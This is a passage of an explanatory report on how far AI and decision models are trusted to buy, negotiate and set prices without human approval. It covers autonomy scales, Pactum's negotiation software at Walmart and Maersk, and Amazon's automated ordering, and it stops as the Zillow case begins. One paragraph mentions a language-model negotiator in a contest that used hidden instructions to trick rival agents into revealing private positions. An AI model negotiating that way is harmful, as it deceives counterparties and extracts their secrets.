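# How far AI models can be trusted to make purchasing, contract and pricing decisions without human approval

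## What is handed over when a model buys, contracts or sets prices

Procurement is how an organisation obtains goods and services from other firms, from noticing a need to paying the bill. In a large company it can involve thousands of suppliers. Pricing is the seller's counterpart. Computers have helped with both for decades, mainly by keeping records, forecasting demand and calculating order quantities. In the 2020s, companies and governments also began to give AI some of the reading, writing and choosing.

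A *language model* is an AI system, trained on text, that reads and writes documents and messages. A *decision model* is a statistical or optimising program that outputs a number or a choice, such as a forecast, a price or an order quantity. A model becomes an *agent* when it uses tools such as email, databases and ordering systems to carry out a task over many steps. It acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation that bears the result, such as being left with boxes the agent ordered in the wrong size.

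IBISWorld's *From Automation to Autonomy* lists purchasing tasks that agents can already perform: checking requests against company policy, collecting supplier information, routing approvals and flagging contracts close to renewal. These tasks don't commit the company to anything, unlike choosing a supplier, agreeing a price or releasing money.

### Renewing a packaging contract

Suppose that a food company uses 500,000 cardboard boxes a year and that its supply contract ends in ten weeks. (The company and its figures are invented.)

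The renewal starts with a request from the factory manager or from an agent that tracks end dates. It draws on the old contract, last year's consumption and the sales forecast. Finding the end date and the notice period is fact-finding, because the answer is written in a document and can be marked right or wrong. Estimating next year's need is calculation, which a decision model can do from past consumption. Deciding whether to switch to a lighter box that costs less but breaks more often takes judgment, which means weighing aims that no rule ranks. Agents can take over much of the clerical work. PwC's *How AI agents are transforming procurement* describes agents that turn a colleague's request into a structured form and check it against policy and approval thresholds.

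Three suppliers then send quotes for the year.

| Supplier | Price per box | Delivery charge | Lead time | Landed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present supplier | €0.42 | €6,000 | 10 days | €216,000 |
| Distant mill | €0.39 | €9,000 | 21 days | €204,000 |
| Local plant | €0.44 | included | 7 days | €220,000 |

Pulling these figures out of three differently formatted documents is fact-finding. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a company agent that puts bids into a common format and highlights the trade-offs between them. Working out the landed cost, which is the quantity times the unit price plus the delivery charge, is calculation. The distant mill is cheapest by €12,000, but the factory cannot wait more than 14 days for boxes. That rules out the mill and leaves two suppliers €4,000 apart. The local plant costs more, but it delivers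 sooner and has a second production line in case the first breaks down, and the company's rules don't determine whether that is worth €4,000 a year.

Bargaining draws on past prices, the rival quotes and an index of paper prices. Some of this work, too, is arithmetic. If the present supplier accepts payment after 60 days instead of 30, and the company borrows at 6%, the concession is worth about €1,065 a year. Deciding how hard to press a supplier whose goodwill the company may need in a shortage takes judgment. Software already does some bargaining by itself, mostly over *tail spend*, the many small purchases that together make up a minor part of a budget and that buyers seldom have time to negotiate. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for such contracts, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

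At the contract stage, the model needs the supplier's draft, the old contract and the company's standard clauses. Suppose the draft ties 60% of the box price to the paper index. Spotting the clause is fact-finding, and working out that a 10% rise in the index would add €12,600 a year is calculation. Deciding whether to accept that risk in return for a lower starting price is again judgment.

After the contract is signed, the work becomes more mechanical. The factory uses about 1,370 boxes a day, so with a lead time of ten days, an ordering program should reorder when stock falls to 13,700 boxes plus a reserve. When the invoice arrives, a person or a program compares it with the order, the delivery note and the contract price. BCG's *From AI Assistance to Agentic Orchestration with Applied AI* (2026) presents one of the consultancy's own tools for this comparison and reports that it typically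 recovers overpayments worth 0.5% to 1% of the spending it can examine. Payment requires the due date and the supplier's bank details. These steps need judgment only when something is odd, such as an email announcing a new bank account the day before a large transfer.

Setting a price combines the same elements. The local plant had to find out what its paper and labour cost, estimate how likely the food company was to accept €0.44, and decide how much margin to give up for a new customer. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) mentions language models that recommend the price of a new deal from old contracts, records of won and lost sales, and the customer's characteristics.

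### How the models divide the work, and how they fail

That chapter is mainly about how Microsoft divides work between a language model and the optimisation software that assigns servers to data centres. A planner can ask in plain language what it would cost to install some servers a week earlier. The language model translates the question into code, usually a small change to the existing mathematical model. The optimisation software solves the changed model, and the language model puts the result into a sentence. A buyer of the boxes might ask what happens if the company excludes every supplier that takes more than 14 days. The language model would add that constraint, and the decision model would recompute the ranking.

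This arrangement keeps arithmetic away from a program that predicts text, but makes the translation the likely point of failure. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report an accuracy of around 90% with GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have long overtaken, so the figure is little guide to today's systems. How the translation fails matters more, because when it is wrong, the optimiser returns an exact solution to the wrong problem, and the answer looks as precise as a correct one. The chapter also notes a lack of tools for validating a complete mathematical model that a language model has written from scratch.

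An error in extracting a fact can also produce a recommendation that looks sound. If the agent reads an outdated quote of €0.42 a box from the local plant, it computes a landed cost of €210,000, ranks the plant first and recommends it. Every step after the reading is correct, but the company pays €4,000 more than its present supplier would have charged, without having decided that a second production line was worth the money. There is still a right answer, which anyone can find by opening the current quote. A company can therefore test the model on a few hundred old quotes, count how often it misreads them, and decide whether the error rate is tolerable. It can also require the agent to attach the source document to each figure.

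No such test exists for a deliberate choice of the local plant. Two experienced buyers with the same facts may disagree about it. The outcome is also weak evidence. If the present supplier's only machine breaks down next spring, the company will regret having stayed, even though staying may have been reasonable given what it knew. An error of judgment usually means that the model weighed the aims differently than the principal would have. The principal can address this by stating its priorities more exactly or by making the choice itself.

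The two are harder to separate than this suggests, because some apparent questions of judgment are facts that nobody wrote down. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem. An agent must choose among four suppliers for a purchase order. It extracts the approved quotes, computes the landed costs, and picks the cheapest supplier that can meet a maximum lead time, which the task does not state. The agent has to find that maximum in a packet of documents or ask a simulated person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question. It can finish the extraction and arithmetic before it has the answer. An agent that never asked about the food company's 14 days would pick the distant mill, even though its working contained no mistakes.

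Both kinds of error can do more harm when a model makes many decisions. A tired buyer who misreads one quote spoils one purchase, but a model that misreads a certain layout will misread it in every quote that uses it. This is a *correlated error*, a mistake repeated across many decisions because those decisions share a model, an instruction or a data source. A low average error rate is little reassurance if all the errors affect the same supplier.

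### Four degrees of autonomy

In *assisted operation*, the model informs or recommends, and a person decides and acts. For example, the model lays out three quotes, and a buyer picks one, writes to the supplier and signs.

Under *approval of each action*, the model prepares an action, but a person must approve it before it takes effect. The agent drafts the counter-offer, the contract and every monthly order, and a buyer must approve each draft. One example is Flowr, which Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe in *Flowr* as a proof of concept with a large supermarket chain. Its agents forecast demand, write purchase orders and deal with suppliers, but a manager must approve every consequential action, such as confirming an order. Each order includes a written reason for the choice of supplier.

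*Review by exception* lets the model act alone within set limits and refers every other case to a person. These *authority limits* restrict what the agent may commit its principal to, such as a maximum of €0.43 a box, a term of one year and a list of permitted clauses. Under these limits, the agent could renew with the present supplier on its own but would have to refer the local plant's offer of €0.44 to a buyer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives a purchasing example in which routine reorders go through, while a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director with the proposed terms, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the referral. The system can also adjust the limits. If an agent repeatedly accepts thin margins from newly found suppliers over a quarter, the system can lower the sum the agent may commit or refer all new suppliers to a person.

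With *end-to-end autonomy*, the model handles a whole class of decisions from request to payment, such as all packaging contracts under €250,000, and no person approves individual decisions. People still choose the class, set the budget and read the reports. This is narrower than the "full autonomy" at the top of some scales, which means performing all tasks without oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that no such agents are in operation yet.

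Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. Most later work builds on the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At its lowest level, the human works without help from the computer. In the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human agrees, and one level higher it goes ahead unless the human objects in time. At the top, it acts without regard to the human. More usefully, the paper splits a task into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out.

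In the box example, the system's autonomy can therefore differ from step to step. The company could let an agent collect quotes and compute landed costs alone, leave the choice of supplier to a buyer, require a person's consent for the contract, and let orders and matching invoices go through with people reviewing only the exceptions. But earlier steps affect later ones. If the agent gathers bids from forty firms and shows the buyer three, it has made most of the decision before the buyer chooses. A buyer who approves a contract based on the agent's summary is also relying on anything the agent misread.

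Several recent scales adapt the idea to AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. They also ask how to keep users from approving actions without looking at them. When every order needs approval, a buyer who sees two hundred correct orders a day may stop reading them. The approval step then still adds salary costs and delay, but nobody is checking the orders.

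The scale closest to the four degrees comes from *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written at ExxonMobil, which runs such systems. It rates an agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the organisation allows it to do. Capability sets only the upper limit on permission. The five levels of permission are performing a single task when called, giving advice, acting under supervision, pursuing a goal within fixed constraints with people on hand for exceptions, and operating within approved policies without routine intervention. The last four correspond roughly to assisted operation, approval of each action, review by exception and end-to-end autonomy. Supervised action is somewhat looser than approval of each action, because an agent at that level may skip approval if someone can reverse or mitigate what it does. Zheng, Dong and colleagues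 expect most applications to stay at the first three levels.

Two of ExxonMobil's own systems illustrate the method. One repairs gaps in drilling data and could plan and run whole repairs by itself, but the company keeps it under supervision because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other systems. The agent may still act, since staff can check its output against the true data and undo the repair. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can independently verify its conclusions and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be removed once it is down the well. Neither decision was based on technical ability. By the same reasoning, a matched invoice for boxes is a good candidate for delegation and a signed contract with a price index is a poor one, because the buyer can prove an invoice error from the documents and get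 a refund from the supplier.

### How far companies had gone by 2026

Surveys suggest that most companies did not yet let models act without human approval. The consultancy BCG, which sells advice on such projects, surveyed more than 200 technology executives and buyers in 2026 and distinguished three modes: recommendations only, actions that people approve first, and independent action within set limits. A clear majority of companies kept a human in control, and 71% named trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier. BCG's separate July overview of purchasing rated chatbots as widely adopted and autonomous agents as still at an early stage.

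The research firm Gartner has less of a stake in any one product, though it too sells advice to these executives. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey from March and April in which 213 procurement executives saw less value from AI in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in other areas. An earlier survey of 101 chief procurement officers found that individual productivity gains were not yet carrying over to teams or whole companies (Gartner, 2026). Both results are consistent with AI mostly preparing decisions for people, but also with AI making decisions itself with little benefit.

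The only figures on bargaining specifically come from Zycus, which sells procurement software. It commissioned a survey of 240 large enterprises in which 82% of senior leaders wanted AI to negotiate for them and 6% had it doing so. Both figures need caution, because Zycus sells a product meant to close that gap and benefits if the gap looks wide.

Broader adoption figures vary too much to be useful here. Ardent Partners' *AI Rising 2026 Pt. 1 (State of Procurement AI Series)* (2026), a survey of 311 procurement leaders sponsored by the software firms ORO Labs and Fairmarkit, put the share using or piloting AI at 58%, according to the summary on ORO Labs' site. A year earlier, ORO Labs' own survey put it at 85%, with 73% beginning to deploy agents (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The earlier survey covered only companies with revenue above $500 million, which may explain part of the difference.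 Neither adoption figure distinguishes agents that fill in forms from agents that sign contracts.

The higher degrees of delegation were so rare in 2026 that surveys reveal little about how they perform. The evidence has to come from individual cases in which a model held real authority over purchases, contracts or prices and someone recorded the result. The question in each case is which decisions can be made without human approval, and under which conditions.

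## Supplier negotiation by software at Walmart and Maersk

Three Estonians founded Pactum in 2019 to build software that negotiates contracts, and Walmart became its first customer. The Danish shipping company Maersk was preparing a trial by 2021. Both companies have used the software mainly for tail spend and other small deals, and both have reported savings. In some of Walmart's deals, no person on the buying side approves the terms.

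### From a supplier list to a signed contract

The buying company first chooses the suppliers. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, Pactum prefers a list of 250 to 300 suppliers, with their contacts and current terms, from which to select the best for a pilot of about 150 negotiations. A pilot's results therefore tend to overstate how well the software would perform across all suppliers, because the less promising ones are left out.

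Next, the company decides what the software may trade. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes how Pactum's staff ask the client for its targets on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, the trade-offs it would accept, and the limits it will not cross. Pactum calls the list of negotiable terms the "contract space" and the statement of how much each term is worth to the client the "value function" (Korjus, *The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform*). *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a 2023 MIT Sloan Management Review article by supply chain researchers Remko van Hoek and Mary Lacity, gives examples of possible trades. A company might offer to pay earlier in return for a discount, replace its right to end the contract whenever it likes with a promise of 60 days' written notice, or offer the supplier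 a chance to sell it more products.

The software then negotiates without the buyer. It emails the supplier, and a person there opens a chat page and answers questions about the supplier's priorities. The software generates many possible contracts, scores them with the value function and presents a few at once. These are all worth the same to the buyer, so the supplier's choice shows what the supplier cares about. Counteroffers follow, and once the two sides agree, the software writes the contract, sends it to both for signature and updates the buyer's records. Cases outside the limits go to the buyer's staff. Suppliers could ask for a human as early as 2020, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Pactum ‘Automatically Negotiates Contracts on a Massive Scale’* (2020).

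Korjus, who now runs Pactum, writes that the software commits to deals independently, which suggests that the buyer's signature is a formality. But if an employee reads each contract before signing it, a human is still approving each deal.

Pactum's website gives an example in which a supplier quotes $10,400, payable after 45 days, and receives three offers that trade price against payment date. Suppose the buyer borrows at 8% a year and the supplier, a small firm, at 18%. (These rates and the offers below are invented.) Each day's delay in payment then saves the buyer about $2.30 in interest and costs the supplier about $5.10. The last two columns of the table subtract this interest from the price.

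| | Price | Paid after | Cost to buyer today | Worth to supplier today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's quote | $10,400 | 45 days | $10,297 | $10,169 |
| Offer A | $10,020 | 15 days | $9,987 | $9,946 |
| Offer B | $10,086 | 45 days | $9,987 | $9,862 |
| Offer C | $10,154 | 75 days | $9,987 | $9,778 |
| Final deal | $10,280 | 15 days | $10,246 | $10,204 |

The buyer doesn't mind which offer the supplier takes. The supplier needs cash, so it prefers offer A, but it asks for a higher price of $10,280. The buyer has set the software a cost limit of $10,250 in today's money. The counteroffer costs $10,246 on that basis, so the software may accept it. Compared with the original quote, the buyer gains $51 and the supplier gains $35, because early payment is worth more to the supplier than it costs the buyer. If the supplier had insisted on $10,300, the cost would have been $10,266, and the software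 would have had to keep bargaining or refer the case to a person.

### What Walmart reported

Walmart tried the software in Canada on suppliers of goods and services that it does not resell, such as carts and fleet services. It chose them because it already had accurate data about their payment terms, according to ASCM, a professional association for supply chain managers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, November 2022), quoted in Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), reported the results. Walmart invited about 100 suppliers, hoping to reach agreement with 20% of them, and succeeded with 64%, in 11 days on average. It saved 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. The conference organiser ProcureCon Supply Chain describes the last result as an extension *of* 35 days, which would be a much larger concession.

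If the 1.5% saving covers only the suppliers that agreed, and all the suppliers were of similar size, Walmart saved just under 1% across all the suppliers it invited.

Later figures are higher. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, which draws on Bloomberg and a company press release, reports a 68% agreement rate and average savings of 3%. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Walmart's chatbot saved an average of 7% to 10%.

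The software may have improved, but the figures also measure different things. By 2023, Walmart had moved from small suppliers in one country to mid-sized suppliers in several, and larger contracts have more terms to negotiate. After the pilot, it could also choose the categories where it expected the biggest savings. In the pilot, Walmart negotiated longer payment terms, whereas it later paid some suppliers early in return for a lower price. Paying 60 days sooner costs a company that borrows at 8% about 1.3% of the invoice. If the 7% to 10% is the price cut before such costs, the real gain is smaller.

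None of these figures comes from a source independent of the project. Michael DeWitt, Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article with van Hoek, Lacity and others. Pactum's own claims give some reason to doubt the highest figure. Martin Rand, then its chief executive, told Kahn in 2021 that customers like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% from each supplier deal, and Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* now gives 1% to 7% as typical. The range in MIT Sloan Management Review starts at the top of Pactum's typical range.

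More seriously, the published results include no control group. Walmart could have divided its 100 suppliers at random and sent half of them a plain email asking for 1.5% off. Some would probably have agreed. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the saving came from the software's bargaining and how much from simply asking. A third group that Walmart didn't contact would have shown how prices were changing anyway. Pactum has the means to run such trials, since Korjus describes experiments on its platform and reports that negotiations in one product save 10% more when the invitations go out on a Monday. But that compares two ways of using the software, and a company deciding whether to adopt it needs a comparison with not using it.

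The accounts also don't cover what happened after the agreement, such as whether the suppliers that gave a discount later delivered late, cut quality, raised their prices at the next renewal or stopped selling to Walmart. Repair costs could easily cancel out a 1.5% saving on store equipment.

Suppliers' opinions are slightly better documented. In the surveys that MIT Sloan Management Review cites, 67% found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. In the press release behind the PYMNTS report, 83% found it easy to use, so one of the accounts may have matched the number to the wrong question. The share of Walmart suppliers who prefer the software to a human negotiator is 75% in PYMNTS, 82% in Pactum's account of a campaign on payment terms, 85% in Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) and 80% in Procurement Magazine's profile of Pactum (2026), which adds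 that these suppliers considered the outcome fair. These may be different surveys, but none of the accounts gives the number of respondents or indicates whether suppliers who refused to negotiate took part. Suppliers also have a reason to speak well of a system that their largest customer has just introduced.

Still, suppliers could plausibly prefer the software. Walmart told Pactum at their first meeting that it was undermanaging 80% of its suppliers, according to Procurement Magazine's profile. A small firm that cleans car parks could not expect a Walmart buyer to discuss its prices or its plans for growth. Without the chatbot, it would usually have received a standard contract with no discussion.

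### Fixed rules or a language model

Accounts of the technology conflict. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the outcomes of such tools "deterministic" and says that this rules out surprises. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* says that Walmart uses Pactum's "LLM agents" (large language model agents), but cites only Pactum's product page. The difference matters for safety because a deterministic program always produces the same output from the same inputs, while a language model composes each reply and may answer the same message differently the next time.

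Pactum's own descriptions indicate that its software bargains by rules and uses language models for supporting work. In 2020, Artificial Lawyer described the platform as rules-based, with some machine learning. Rand later explained to Lyons, in *Using AI to Reach Agreement*, published by the software company Docusign, an investor in Pactum, that language models did not do the bargaining because a supplier could talk one into revealing the client's secrets. He said Pactum used them only behind the scenes, to sift data. According to Korjus's more recent description, rules calculate the offers and counteroffers, while language models add information to supplier profiles, look for negotiation opportunities and personalise messages, and all the wording is reviewed. In June 2026, Procurement Magazine still described the underlying technology as rule-based and deterministic. An IEEE Spectrum article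 quoted by Human Progress likewise describes the language models as gathering information and identifying suppliers, but not writing new clauses.

The system is therefore a hybrid, and "LLM agents" is the wrong name for the part that bargains. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) divides the work in the same way for freight rates. A deterministic engine sets every number, and a language model, if there is one, only writes the sentences around it.

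This division makes it much less likely that a supplier will talk the software into a bad deal, because no plea, bluff or lie can change a fixed limit of $10,250. Rand's worry about secrets was also reasonable. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a large contest between language-model negotiators in which one entrant used hidden instructions to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions. Fixed rules also let an auditor rerun a negotiation and find out why the software made an offer.

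But the claim that surprises cannot happen is too strong. Korjus explains that the software adjusts its opening offers based on earlier results. If truckers readily accept the first price for a route, it lowers the next offer, and if none accepts, it raises it. Each step follows a rule, yet after a few hundred negotiations the software may be offering prices that nobody at the client foresaw. Rules also can't correct a wrong input, such as an outdated contract price, so a deterministic program is as open to correlated errors as any other.

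The inputs increasingly come from software as well. By late 2026, Pactum was selling "digital workers" that read suppliers' quotes, extract the prices and terms, and decide whether to use an existing contract, negotiate with one supplier or invite several to compete. If the software misread a quote, the bargaining rules would start from the wrong prices or terms. Pactum says the software must agree with the client's own reviewers in 99% of cases before it acts alone. It also says its software handles more than 122,000 purchase requests a year, so a 1% disagreement rate would affect more than 1,220 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the disagreements concern a missing cost code or the choice of supplier.

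Walmart's results are weak evidence of how far a language model can be trusted, because they come from a system in which people fixed the terms and software calculated the offers from rules. A company that lets a language model set the terms would need new tests, even if its suppliers saw the same chat window.

### Maersk's truck routes and electronic auctions

Maersk needs trucks to carry containers inland, often on routes with too little traffic to justify an auction. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Maersk chooses a supplier for a region in advance, and the chatbot leads the negotiation when Maersk needs that supplier. In FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*, Rand said the software contacts local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship reaches port and agrees on the routes with them. The truckers get guaranteed volume and can plan their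 work, while Maersk gets a current market price instead of an annual contract rate that fuel costs may make outdated.

Maersk kept more control than Walmart. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Maersk's software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, but that a human expert approves the final agreement. This is close to approval of each action. Walmart uses review by exception, letting AI negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval.

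Pactum's case study *a top 5 global logistics company achieves 29% lower trucking route rates* reports a 96% success rate in securing new routes, at costs 29% below existing rates, but does not name the customer. Trucking prices change with fuel costs and demand, so a fall in the market could explain part of the difference. Pulley (2022) reported in *Can AI Negotiate The Best Freight Rates?* that Maersk's investment arm put money into Pactum in 2022, so Maersk's praise also needs some caution.

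Maersk's best-known savings figure comes from MIT Sloan Management Review, which reports that the company saved 7% to 8% on $1 billion of annual spending. It also reports that Walmart International gained 5% or more on over $7 billion. Both figures cover several kinds of automated negotiation, including electronic auctions, and not just the chatbot. Maersk had held more than 10,000 electronic auctions by June 2023, and Walmart used them for 65% of its 2022 spending on goods and services not for resale.

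In an electronic auction, suppliers that the buyer has already approved bid against each other for the same contract and can see how they are doing. Walmart has had up to 150 suppliers bidding at once, over several rounds in about two hours. Competition brings the price down, and the software mostly collects bids and compares them. The chatbot, by contrast, usually bargains with one supplier and looks for trades across several terms. Jacob Gorm Larsen, Maersk's head of digital procurement, told Kahn that an auction on price alone reveals little about what suppliers could offer on delivery times or payment terms, and that it may drive away suppliers with better service. Because an auction's success comes from competition among suppliers, it isn't evidence that software can judge which concessions to make.

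### How companies widen the software's authority

Most companies don't hand over a whole negotiation to software at the start. Pactum's *Autonomous Procurement Platform* offers three modes, in which the software monitors and helps, advises, or carries out the work within approved rules. Clients can start with one mode and expand over time.

Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents, described in October 2026 how customers gradually let its agents negotiate alone. He was speaking on a podcast of the venture capital firm a16z, which 鲍 reported in Chinese in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. According to Keil, no customer begins with a fully autonomous negotiator, because customers trust neither the start-up nor the technology. At first, the agent proposes a move in each round of bargaining, and a person confirms it before the agent sends it. The person's corrections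 teach the agent the company's preferences and limits. As trust grows, customers let the agent negotiate alone over purchases worth a few thousand dollars, then tens of thousands, and in some cases hundreds of thousands.

For long-term contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps experts involved and the agent advises them during the talks. In Keil's example, a supplier demands 10% more because oil has risen by 10%. The agent points out that oil-based materials make up only 30% of the part, so the justified increase is much smaller. (Keil said about 4%, though 30% of 10% is 3%.)

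Confirming every round, rather than only approving the final contract, lets a buyer catch the agent's mistakes while there is still time to correct them. A buyer who sees only the finished contract can tell that the price is acceptable, but not that the agent conceded a longer notice period when the supplier would have settled for faster payment. Confirming each round also produces a record of how often people changed the agent's proposals and why, though the record is of little use if they confirm proposals without reading them.

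A spending limit is also an incomplete measure of the software's authority. A $10,000 order may cost far more than $10,000 if it renews automatically or commits the buyer to a single supplier. Raising the limit to $100,000 can also change how suppliers behave, because a supplier with more at stake may send an experienced negotiator. Success with small orders is therefore better evidence for raising the limit on similar contracts with similar suppliers than for raising it elsewhere.

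Seema Amble, a partner at a16z, pointed out on the same podcast that a system that is right 70% to 80% of the time can still leave people reviewing all of its output. They can limit their review to exceptions only if the software can identify which cases to refer to them.

### A poor negotiator or none

Keil argues for starting with small purchases because, he says, large companies without agents ignore anything under $50,000. A start-up that bills one of them $40,000 may find that nobody tries to bargain. Using an imperfect negotiator then carries almost no risk, because it is still better than not negotiating. Rand made a similar case to Kahn, estimating that the average Fortune 500 company had $240 million tied up in inefficient small deals. Both men sell negotiating agents, but even without their estimates, it is clear that a company can't assign a buyer to every small order, such as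 one for light bulbs.

The argument is strongest when the software asks only for a lower price on the same goods under the same contract. If the supplier refuses, the company pays what it would have paid anyway. Tail spend also involves many similar deals, so the company can compare them to measure the software's results, and a bad deal costs little.

It is weaker once the software can give something in return. In the $10,400 example, the buyer's gain of $51 depends on the 8% interest rate that a person entered. If money actually costs the company 15%, the original quote costs $10,208 in today's money and the final deal $10,217, so the company has lost $9 by negotiating. MIT Sloan Management Review notes that a chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. With the same mistake in all of them, the software would report savings of about $102,000 while the company lost about $18,000. Korjus says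 the value function keeps the software from offering deals that create a loss, but this is true only if the value function is right.

Suppliers can also adapt. The start-up with the $40,000 bill might learn that its customer's software always asks for 5% off. It could then bill $42,000 and grant the discount, for a final price of $39,900. The software would record a saving of $2,100, although the customer would pay only $100 less than the original bill.

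The cost of damaged supplier relations is harder to estimate. Kahn noted that some contractors may take offence at having to negotiate with a chatbot, and a teaching case on Walmart and Maersk from the Thunderbird School of Global Management describes how difficult it can be to maintain relationships with suppliers. Pactum responds that the software applies the same clear rules to every supplier and passes sensitive cases to a buyer. Procurement Magazine adds that suppliers who previously received no attention are better off with some. These are fair replies to concerns about how the negotiation is conducted, but they don't address the terms suppliers are asked to accept. Pactum advertises that taking ten more days to pay for $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million in cash. This is worth about $2.2 million a year to a buyer that borrows at 8%, but costs its suppliers about $4.9 million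 a year if they borrow at 18%. Suppliers may accept because they depend on the customer, then try to recover the money through higher prices or poorer service.

The gain per deal is often small enough for such reactions to matter. Pactum reports more than 50,000 negotiations in its supplier campaigns and more than $21 million in discounts, or roughly $420 per negotiation, not counting longer payment terms. At that rate, losing one supplier that costs $42,000 to replace would cancel out the discounts from a hundred negotiations.

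Low spending is therefore a good first test for choosing which suppliers to hand over to the software, but it is not enough. A factory may spend $3,000 a year on a seal that its production line can't run without and only one workshop makes. The company should keep that contract with a human buyer, or at least forbid the software to press for a discount, and start automating with suppliers it could replace within a week.

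## Automated ordering at Amazon and automated home buying at Zillow

Years before companies used language models in purchasing, Amazon and the property website Zillow let decision models commit money. Both companies first used the models to make recommendations to staff, then let them act. Amazon extended its ordering software across its retail business, while Zillow closed its home-buying business in November 2021 after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in a single quarter.

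### How Amazon automated its orders

Amazon buys many of the goods it sells before customers order them. Employees called vendor managers used to decide how much detergent each warehouse should hold, negotiate the price with the manufacturer and place the orders. In 2012, senior managers began to question whether people needed to do this work. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz describes what followed in his book *Always Day One*, excerpted in TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*.

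Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, and his team first tried textbook forecasting methods. These worked for perhaps 1,000 of Amazon's 20 million products but failed for those that sold only occasionally. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing them with what Amazon's staff had ordered. Once the predictions were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the vendor managers' software to assist with ordering. In 2015, Amazon let the system do the ordering, under the name "Hands off the Wheel". Senior managers then set targets for the share of retail decisions that staff should leave entirely to the system.

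Amazon later automated some negotiation with suppliers. Around 2016, it moved its "lightning deals", short promotions of popular goods, to an online portal, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). A handbag maker entered its offer there, and the software decided whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many bags it would buy. The supplier could no longer haggle, so the software did less bargaining than Pactum's does. An undated Amazon job advertisement described more ambitious automation, with machines making the final decisions in negotiations with tens of thousands of suppliers.

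At first, vendor managers could easily change the software's orders. If a brand told them about an upcoming advertising campaign, they could order more to meet demand the algorithm had not forecast. Later, they had to justify each change, and in some cases the head of the product category had to approve it. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that staff gradually lost the freedom to decide what to order, even for big holidays.

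This meant that the software could place an order without human approval, but a person might need permission to change it. Such a rule can be useful because buyers who change orders on a hunch may do worse than the forecast, and a written reason lets the company check later whether the change helped. But staff who also have a target for leaving orders unchanged have a reason not to mention the advertising campaign, and the company then loses information that its sales records don't contain.

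Staff could still correct the data that the software used. In a second excerpt, TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, Herbrich says that vendor managers stopped deciding how many units to buy and instead worked out which inputs were wrong. For example, the system once failed to forecast demand for basic fashion products such as white socks, which should be easy. A review found 58,000 colour categories in the data, and misspelled colours had distorted the forecasts. The forecasts recovered after Amazon standardised the names. Because the error was correlated across products, a buyer who raised the order for one brand of socks would not have fixed the forecasts for all the others.

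Approving each order would have been impractical at Amazon's scale. Herbrich said a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and later handled 10,000 to 100,000, though an Amazon spokesperson said the numbers were only an example. If each manager handled 300 products, 20 million products would need about 67,000 managers.

A former employee told Kantrowitz that the staff in some categories had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years, and that almost everyone he knew in retail had become a product or program manager who developed new products and services. Harvard Business Review's *How Amazon Automated Work and Put Its People to Better Use* (2020) presents this as a model for automating work without dismissing people. The Los Angeles Times, however, mentions a rare round of layoffs in 2018, a series of executive departures, and former staff who went to work for brands that sell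 on Amazon.

There is little public evidence that the software ordered better than people. Amazon's simulations were a sensible test, since they compared the software with staff over the same year, but the published accounts don't give the results. Such simulations also miss unmet demand, because if Amazon ran out of a jacket in December, its records don't show how many more customers wanted one. Kwon called the software "a better model" and appealed to the numbers, but didn't give any. The hands-off targets measured how much work staff had handed over, not whether the warehouses held the right goods. Amazon kept extending the programme for years at its own risk, which suggests that the orders were at least good enough, but savings on salaries could have justified that even if the orders were slightly worse.

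### How Zillow's estimate became an offer

Zillow has published estimates of house prices, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018, it began buying houses under the name Zillow Offers. It planned to repair each house lightly, resell it quickly and earn money from fees, while keeping the gain or loss on each house within about 2%.

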